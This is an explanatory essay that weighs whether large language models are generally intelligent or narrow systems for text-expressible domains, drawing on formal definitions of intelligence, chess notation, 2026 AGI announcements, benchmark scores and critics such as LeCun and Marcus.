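# Are language models generally intelligent, or competent only where problems can be written as text?

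## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are computer programs that read and write text. They can hold conversations, write software, prove theorems and play games. Some researchers think this range of ability makes them generally intelligent already. Others consider them narrow systems that work in an unusually large number of fields. Code, mathematics and chess each have a standard written notation, so a system that is good at manipulating text could do well in all three and still be poor at most of what people do without writing it down. A third group thinks "general or narrow?" is a badly framed question.

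The question is hard to answer partly because its terms are vague. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here, but neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. The phrase "can be written as text" is just as vague, since a computer can store almost anything as a string of characters.

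### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Software first splits text into tokens, short units such as a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next.

Developers set the weights by training. They run the network on the beginning of a passage that somebody wrote and check how much probability it gave to the actual next token. Then they adjust the weights slightly to raise that probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability. In bits, the penalty is 1 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, 2 for a quarter, and about 10 for one in a thousand. Over trillions of tokens, these small adjustments produce a network that predicts text well. To write, the software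 picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

Predicting the next token can require a network to learn much more than which tokens often follow others. Suppose the text so far is the opening of a chess game, "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". A network can do fairly well here by learning that "Nc6" often comes next. Forty moves in, the game probably matches no earlier one, and the surest way to predict well is to track, in some form, where the pieces are.

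This stage, called pretraining, produces a network that continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs. Developers therefore train it further on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a whole answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called a reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from people who compare answers, or from a second network that has learned to predict their preferences. For some tasks an ordinary program can do the scoring, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for proofs. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. It costs little enough to use on a very large scale, and it lets a model find solutions that nobody wrote down. Programming and mathematics have both plentiful text and automatic checking,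 so it is hard to tell which of the two accounts for a model's skill in them.

A multimodal model takes in images, sound or video as well as text. A common design for images adds a separate network, called an image encoder, that cuts the picture into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches. A connecting layer converts these lists into the model's internal format for tokens, and the model processes patches and words together. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, a benchmark that poses the same problems in text and in images, trace this approach to the Flamingo and BLIP families of models, which connected existing vision and language networks. Other developers train on images and text together from the start. In both cases, a picture of a chessboard reaches the model as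 lists of numbers with no label for the white queen's position, whereas a line of chess notation gives that position directly.

A model in use usually runs inside a harness, software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system. They admit that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

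### Narrow and general

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could do nothing except play chess. To explain what machines of the time lacked, Legg and Hutter wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, was a far weaker chess player than Deep Blue, but it could draft a letter, translate it, explain a joke and repair a short program without separate engineering for each task.

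A system is narrow if it handles one clearly bounded task or set of tasks and general if it handles a wide range, regardless of how well it performs them. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

Deep Blue is easy to classify as narrow because chess is obviously a single task. Language models are harder to classify because they do thousands of tasks that might all be versions of one task. People who call the models narrow suspect that this is the case.

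### Breadth and economic value

The term AGI is older than any of these models. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. People have since used it for quite different measurements.

One is breadth, the range of different tasks a system does well. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, drew up a grid with breadth on one axis and performance on the other. Their placements describe the systems of 2023:

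| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
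| Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks add to a system's generality, but Morris and colleagues do not require them. They do not specify which tasks count or what share a system must pass, though they guess the share will be very high. Others have objected to using only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality itself in levels.

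Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on which people it is compared with. A chess program can easily beat the typical adult and still lose to the typical club player. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues, in DeepMind's newer framework, test ten mental faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses ten abilities and gives each a tenth of the total score, so that excellence in mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory. By its count, the AI systems of 2025 solved roughly half of its tests, many of which were simple.

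OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Autonomy is part of this definition, whereas Morris and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension. They like that the definition does not depend on how a system works inside, and that economic value gives researchers something to measure. They object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, and that a capable system might earn nothing because law or custom keeps it out of use. The charter also leaves unclear whether physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing count. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests to them that the company did not mean to include robots. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, does not clarify this in *Our principles*, which repeats the company's mission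 to make AGI benefit everyone but not the definition.

### Success averaged over environments

Legg and Hutter worked through dozens of definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program, or a person pushing buttons.
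- $\mu$ is an environment: anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate, including the odds of any chance events, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
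- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total, and it halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

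The sum, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's universal intelligence. The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Its expected reward in chess is high, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter are not even sure that people would score especially well, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

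Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, since no program can compute $K$ for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports including a wide range of environments but rejects weighting them by Occam's razor. This objection has some force here, because environments with very short descriptions are tidy and rule-governed, more like noughts and crosses than a kitchen. The formula therefore gives the most weight to problems that are easy to write down.

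### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well has shown general ability because they had to learn the game, whereas a chess program's skill mainly shows the ability of its programmers.

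What he wants to measure is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to master a task it has not met before. His full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity for several of its terms. In outline, each task contributes

$$\text{expected value of} \quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contained when it started. Experience is the relevant new information it received while practising. Generalization difficulty measures how far the behaviour that works in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that worked in practice.

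Chollet illustrates this last term with points on a line. During training, a system learns that the point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 the label "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly.

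An invented example shows the effect of the denominator. Two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needed experience of 0.1 and the other 0.9, they score 2.5 and 0.5, so the first counts as five times as intelligent even though both are equally skilled at the task.

For language models, a lot depends on whether pretraining counts as priors or as experience. *PotARCin* (2026), which uses Chollet's sense of the term, counts only the few worked examples that come with each puzzle as experience, so everything useful that the model brings from pretraining belongs under priors. By this measure, a model gets little credit for playing decent chess after reading millions of chess games, but a great deal for mastering a newly invented game in a few dozen moves.

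Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and his formula has no pass mark. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests descended from his, uses human ability as the pass mark in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### Canonical textual representation

Chess also supplies the standard example of a problem that fits into text. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) records a chess position in a single line. The starting position takes 56 characters:

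`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

Spaces divide the line into six fields, which the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994) defines.

| Field | Here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | `rnbqkbnr/…/RNBQKBNR` | The board row by row, from Black's home row down to White's, with slashes between rows. Small letters are Black's pieces and capitals White's: r for rook, n knight, b bishop, q queen, k king, p pawn. A digit counts empty squares, so `8` is an empty row. |
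| Side to move | `w` | White moves next. |
| Castling | `KQkq` | White and Black both keep the right to castle (a joint move of king and rook) on the king's side and the queen's side. |
| En passant | `-` | No pawn has just advanced two squares. If one had, this field would name the square it skipped, where an enemy pawn might capture it. |
| Halfmove clock | `0` | Turns since the last capture or pawn move, which players need for the fifty-move draw rule. |
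| Move number | `1` | The game is at its first move. |

If White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, the line becomes `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1`. The `4P3` shows the pawn after four empty squares in its new row, and the `1` in `PPPP1PPP` marks the square it left. The `b` means Black is to move, and `e3` is the square the pawn skipped.

FEN is a canonical textual representation, meaning an agreed written notation that captures everything relevant to a problem. David Forsyth, a Scottish journalist, published his system in 1883 as a shorthand for adjourned chess games. It recorded only where the pieces stood, leaving out whose turn it was and who could castle, which players also need to know. Steven Edwards added the other fields in the 1990s so that computers could read the notation. FEN still does not record earlier positions, so it cannot show whether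 a position has occurred three times, which is one of the grounds for claiming a draw. A complete list of moves can show this. Whether a notation is complete therefore depends on the question someone wants to answer with it.

Tang and colleagues looked for fields with a standard notation in both text and pictures and chose four: chess, chemistry, music and graph theory (the study of networks of points and lines). SMILES strings represent a molecule's atoms and bonds as a row of characters, ABC notation represents tunes, and adjacency matrices are tables that show which points in a network are linked. Free software converts each of these into a picture. The conversion loses some visual detail, such as the exact position of a dot in a network diagram, but nothing that the problem depends on. Source code is an even stronger case than these notations, because a program is itself written as text.

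Chemists use the word "canonical" more strictly. In SMILES, ethanol can be `CCO` or `OCC`, depending on which atom the writer starts with. *MolReps* (2026) distinguishes "canonical" SMILES, the single preferred spelling, from randomized spellings of the same molecule. For deciding whether a problem can be written as text, having a single spelling matters less than whether the string leaves anything out.

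Tying a shoelace has no standard notation comparable to FEN, which records a chess position as a line of text. Written instructions exist, and mathematicians who study knots have codes that record the order in which a cord passes over and under itself. Such a code is enough to distinguish a good bow from a granny knot. But it omits how stiff the lace is, how fast it is slipping and how hard each hand is pulling, which determine whether the next finger movement will work. These quantities vary along the lace and change from one instant to the next. No community has agreed on a way to write them down, probably because nobody who ties shoes has needed one.

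Judging whether a wobbling ladder is safe is similar. Someone standing on it goes by how fast it sways, whether it creaks, how much the ground gives under one of its feet, and how their own weight shifts. The written description "The ladder wobbles slightly" leaves out these details and could apply to a safe ladder or a dangerous one.

A computer can still write the scene down as text. One second of high-definition video (1,920 by 1,080 pixels, three colour values each, 30 frames) comes to about 187 million numbers, which can be printed out. Most of them describe the wall and the sky, and nothing in the printout marks the few that matter. The friction under the ladder's foot is missing because a camera does not measure it. Once an engineer has measured the angle, the load and the friction, the ladder becomes a textbook exercise of a few lines, but the engineer had no notation to work from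 when finding out what was relevant and putting numbers on it.

The claim that language models can handle "anything that can be written down" is nearly empty if any string of characters counts as writing. It is informative only about problems that can be written compactly without losing relevant information.

### One system, several verdicts

The definitions already led to different conclusions about ChatGPT in 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that year that the leading language models were AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues also classed ChatGPT as general, but at the lowest level, because it was unreliable at most of what it tried. They place the charter's threshold three levels higher, at Exceptional. ChatGPT therefore qualified as AGI on breadth alone but fell far short of the charter's economic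 standard. By Chollet's definition, much of its skill was the kind that developers can produce by adding training data.

Verdicts on whether language models are generally intelligent still differ, even though the models have become stronger. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. The AGI Society also lists Astra's scores on more practical tests: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It lists no human scores for these two tests, so we can't tell from the results whether Astra meets the charter's standard, but both scores are well short of perfect.

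The definitions differ most on physical work. Morris and colleagues count it in a system's favor but don't require it. Burnell and colleagues list motor movements among the outputs they would test. In Legg and Hutter's sum, a room with an untied shoe is one more environment, with a tiny weight. Read literally, the charter covers physical jobs such as roofing and nursing. A model that matched the best mathematicians and did as well on most other mental tasks, but could not tie a shoelace, would rank near the top of DeepMind's general column. It would still fail to meet the charter's definition if most of the work that people pay for needs hands.

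## The case that language models are already generally intelligent

People who call language models generally intelligent usually start with the range of tasks one model can do. The same model can draft a contract, repair a program, translate a poem and prove a theorem, and hardly anyone can do all four well. We call people generally intelligent anyway, and they see no good reason to hold a machine to a higher standard.

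### The argument from breadth

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made an early version of this case in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared that year's chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower and less reliable than any modern one. People still regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because, unlike its predecessors, it could be programmed for all sorts of calculations. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected ChatGPT and its rivals to get the same recognition decades later. They knew that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but they thought that fixing every such flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

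The essay listed five ways in which the models were general. They could discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, work in dozens of languages, and often handle images or sound. They could also take on a new task from a description in the prompt, without further training. One example is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", which no engineer had planned for. By contrast, MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatment for them, because its engineers had planned for nothing else.

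Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call language models competent at nearly any "information task" that people can do, provided that the task "can be posed and answered using natural language" and that someone can measure the result. They add that manual labour was still a major challenge for the most sophisticated AI. Someone who thinks language models are narrow systems for text could accept this and object only to calling the models "general".

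In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to linguistics and machine learning, restated the case in *Nature*. They started from a common informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argued that a system doesn't have to be perfect or master every field to qualify, because we don't require either of people, and even experts make mistakes in their own fields. Nor does it have to work like a human brain or outperform people.

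Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, roughly what Alan Turing proposed testing in 1950 by having a machine try to pass as human in a written exchange. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier consists of revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models meet the first two tiers, and that few people ever reach the third. They think we should infer a machine's intelligence from its conversation and behaviour, as we do with other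 people, without looking inside it.

### Results from 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, seven months after the Nature article. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores in many fields for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Field | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% |
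| Exploiting flaws in software | ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| Computer-aided design | BenchCAD | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| Reading printed music | OpenScore String Quartets | 0.19 | 0.84 (1 is perfect) |
| Health | HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Genetics | GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |

Astra has solved nearly all the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the same tier, so more than one company's models have this ability. In the string quartet test, models must turn printed sheet music into a machine-readable score. Results rose from 0.19 to 0.84 between two successive OpenAI models.

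The scores are uneven, and a little over a third on GeneBench Pro does not show mastery of genetics. But a person with this record across seven such different fields would be astonishing, which is enough for the argument from breadth.

Solving a problem that nobody had solved is better evidence of ability than passing an exam with known answers. OpenAI published two results on the gaps between prime numbers along with Astra, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) credits the model with helping to improve a result in that area. Within days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is to determine whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions in three dimensions.

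The AGI Society explains that an unreleased OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. The proof is evidence that some model can do mathematics of the highest order. But the argument from breadth is about a single system, so the proof adds to the case for general intelligence only if the model that produced it is also good at contracts, genetics and the rest.

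### The announcements of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". NDTV (2026), citing The Verge, also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called the concept of AGI blurry and said most people's threshold for it would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one.

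He did offer a rough criterion in that interview, asking whether a system can learn from the people who use it and adapt to what they need. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself, and he thinks note-taking has worked surprisingly well. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he also calls the debate over how far text models can go settled, saying "it is going to go to AGI".

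Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. He had said something similar in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fortune (2026) reported then that Fridman had proposed an unusual test, whether an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AI had reached that point, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value forever. Fortune (2026) noted that Huang's September post did not mention this test, and the post did not mention any other.

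The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, replied within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of a corporate takeover of a scientific question. The objection is fair against Huang, whose company sells the chips OpenAI uses to train its models. It applies less to Brockman, who at least described what he was looking for, though he set no pass mark. It does not apply to Chen and colleagues, who stated their standard and their evidence.

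Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected other doubts. ARC Prize, whose unfamiliar games Astra had just mastered, declined to call it AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because the term has no stable definition. But without a stable definition, the claim that Astra is not AGI is as unsupported as the claim that it is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

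Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted more specifically that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The argument from breadth is weak on this point. The fact that nobody masters everything is a good reason to excuse a model for not knowing number theory or Finnish, since most people don't know them either, but a much poorer reason to excuse it for failing at something nearly every child can do.

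### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, and concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Some of the tests can be done entirely in text, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something its designers cannot explain. For these two, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Other tests require physical action. The Wozniak Coffee Test requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and strong scores on FrontierMath are very weak evidence that a model could do this.

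The society also included ten tasks from a wager between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if AI systems could do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Brundage would give $20,000 if they could not. The tasks, none of which requires hands, include following a new film well enough to know when to laugh, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus wrote in comments on Astra's launch, reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof comes close to the proof-conversion task, but that task requires converting arbitrary proofs from the literature,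 not just one.

Forrester seems right to object that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence. Three of them call for work at the level of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, and a system can't complete eight tasks without doing at least one of these. Nearly every adult would fail. The tasks may be a good way to settle a bet about how fast AI will improve, but failing them can't show that a system lacks the kind of intelligence ordinary people have.

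Marcus is also one of the authors of *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a gentler standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult.

### Scores on ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as a score of 100 across ten abilities, each worth ten points. The abilities come from a theory that psychologists developed from a century of test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
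|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Supporters of the general view can point out that the overall score rose 30 points in about two years. The breakdown of the score fits their view less well. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the three abilities that depend most on written material, but 10 of the 20 for seeing and hearing. However, it also scored zero for learning new things and retaining them, and it would lose those points even if every new fact arrived in writing, so the limits of text don't explain all of its weaknesses.

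These scores are for 2025 models, and in August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website listed nothing newer than GPT-5. A newer model might score above zero for memory. OpenAI describes an experimental feature of its coding tool, Codex, that lets Astra keep notes through a long job and search earlier parts of its work. Brockman would count that as memory. A tester would have to decide whether notes in a file meet the requirement to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store" new information, and whether to credit the model or the harness.

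### A general factor across models

Psychologists use "general" in a more technical sense. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as vocabulary and mentally rotating a shape. The average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, a study from 2024. Factor analysis is a method of looking for hidden quantities that could account for such correlations. The simplest version has only one:

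$$x_{ij} = \lambda_i \, g_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $j$'s score on test $i$, and $g_j$ is that person's level of the general factor, which is hidden. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly test $i$ depends on the factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affected the score. If these leftovers are unrelated to the factor and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.7 would correlate at 0.49, and the factor would account for 49% of the variation in each. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores.

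Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models rather than people. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository. They removed near-duplicates, then models that had vanished from the site, then models with similar names and the same number of weights, which left 591. They used twelve tests of reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. In one, HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

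Ilić and Gignac found that models good at one test were generally good at the others, and that the scores fit a statistical model with a strong general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Models with more weights scored higher on both factors, though with diminishing returns. The results were similar when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models.

Even so, they call what they measured "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", and they leave open whether it is intelligence. Gignac had earlier, with Szodorai, defined artificial intelligence by performance on novel tasks. A model that has read a great deal of exam-like material may be showing what it has absorbed, as a well-drilled pupil does, and the scores alone don't distinguish this from intelligence.

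The factor is also weaker evidence for general intelligence than its name suggests. It describes how models differ from each other. If some models are larger and have trained on more text, they will do better on all twelve tests, and a general factor will appear whether they reason or rely on memory. All twelve tests were in writing, so the factor is general only across written tests. It also doesn't show how capable the models are, since researchers have found general factors in dogs and deer. Gignac and Szodorai accept this last point. They propose defining AGI as a pattern of correlated abilities that weak systems can have as well as strong ones.

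### Whether behaviour is enough

Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from what a system does. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected with an old thought experiment about a machine that only looks up replies in a table. The table lists every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible next reply beside each. The machine would converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent.

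Such a table could never exist. With 30 symbols, there are about $10^{1477}$ possible texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin grants that the table is impossibly large, but his point is that correct behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He is right, but it doesn't follow that language models are unintelligent. They are vastly smaller than the table, so they must produce most of their replies in some way other than looking them up.

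Maudlin's further argument, which is harder to answer, is that knowing engineers built a model to produce human-like text should change what we conclude from the text. When we judge that a person is intelligent, we also know that a human brain produced the behaviour. Similarly, a shopper can trust a quick glance at fruit until they learn that a factory has been making convincing fakes. When asked, Maudlin said that no level of performance alone would persuade him. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already rejected this kind of criticism, writing that if a system passes a good test, its construction shouldn't matter, and if the test isn't good enough, someone should improve it. No new benchmark result will settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ on whether benchmark results could ever be enough. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026)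 traces the Nature argument to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Turing.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, which is odd if they can now hire a general intelligence. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence may produce profit but isn't defined by it. A brilliant employee, for example, can work for a firm that has no idea what to do with them. Marcus's observation is still some evidence about the models' reliability, which short tests measure badly.

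Critics also object to how much text the models need. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one year. The two are equally good at chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* also objects to the resources the models use, comparing the models to a projectile from a huge cannon whose makers point to a bird and say that they too have achieved flight.

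### People who cannot move or see

Chen and colleagues argue that language models don't need a body to be generally intelligent, answering the most common objection to calling them general. They cite Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nobody thought this made him less intelligent. They add that we would consider an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. *A Definition of AGI* also leaves out motor skills, in order to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". But it gives ten points for visual processing, so a blind adult could score at most 90 and would not count as generally intelligent under its rule. Blind people plainly are generally intelligent, which is a good reason not to treat every missing ability as disqualifying.

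Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the Nature authors change their definition halfway through. They first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, some of which involve controlling a body. When critics bring this up, the authors call the demand for bodily control anthropocentric, although their own definition refers to humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The radio alien might well have general intelligence without being able to do most of what people do.

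Hawking's case shows that a person can lose nearly all movement and remain generally intelligent, but not that a mind could become generally intelligent through text alone. Hawking could see and hear, and he had grown up walking, handling objects and watching other people before he became ill. Will Conner makes part of this point at Daily Nous, arguing that Hawking was an embodied human being with technological help, nothing like a brain in a vat. For language models, the harder question is what they could have learned from writing. One contributor to Leiter Reports describes law professors who found that the models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models learning from written judgments, in which judges often leave out the decisive reasons.

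## The case that they are narrow systems for symbolic domains

In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, Yann LeCun said, "Much of human knowledge and thought has nothing to do with language." He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, however useful the resulting models may be.

LeCun built some of the first convolutional neural networks, which computers use to recognise images, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years. He left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He therefore has a financial interest in this argument, as Huang has in the opposite one. But Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that a competitor, Demis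 Hassabis, whose company Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models, also said language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun told Gamble that language models work so well in coding and mathematics because in those fields "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". A student solving an equation gets each line from the one above it by rules for rewriting symbols, without needing to look at anything off the page. Similarly, what a program does follows from its text. LeCun thinks everyday common sense and planning don't work this way.

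Yann LeCun has argued all year that language models handle text and code well but not data from the physical world. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he granted that they can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals from video cameras and industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. In Seoul in October, he said that predicting the next word suits predictable sequences, such as those in programming and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is much less predictable than language. 凤凰网 reported the talk in Chinese in *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

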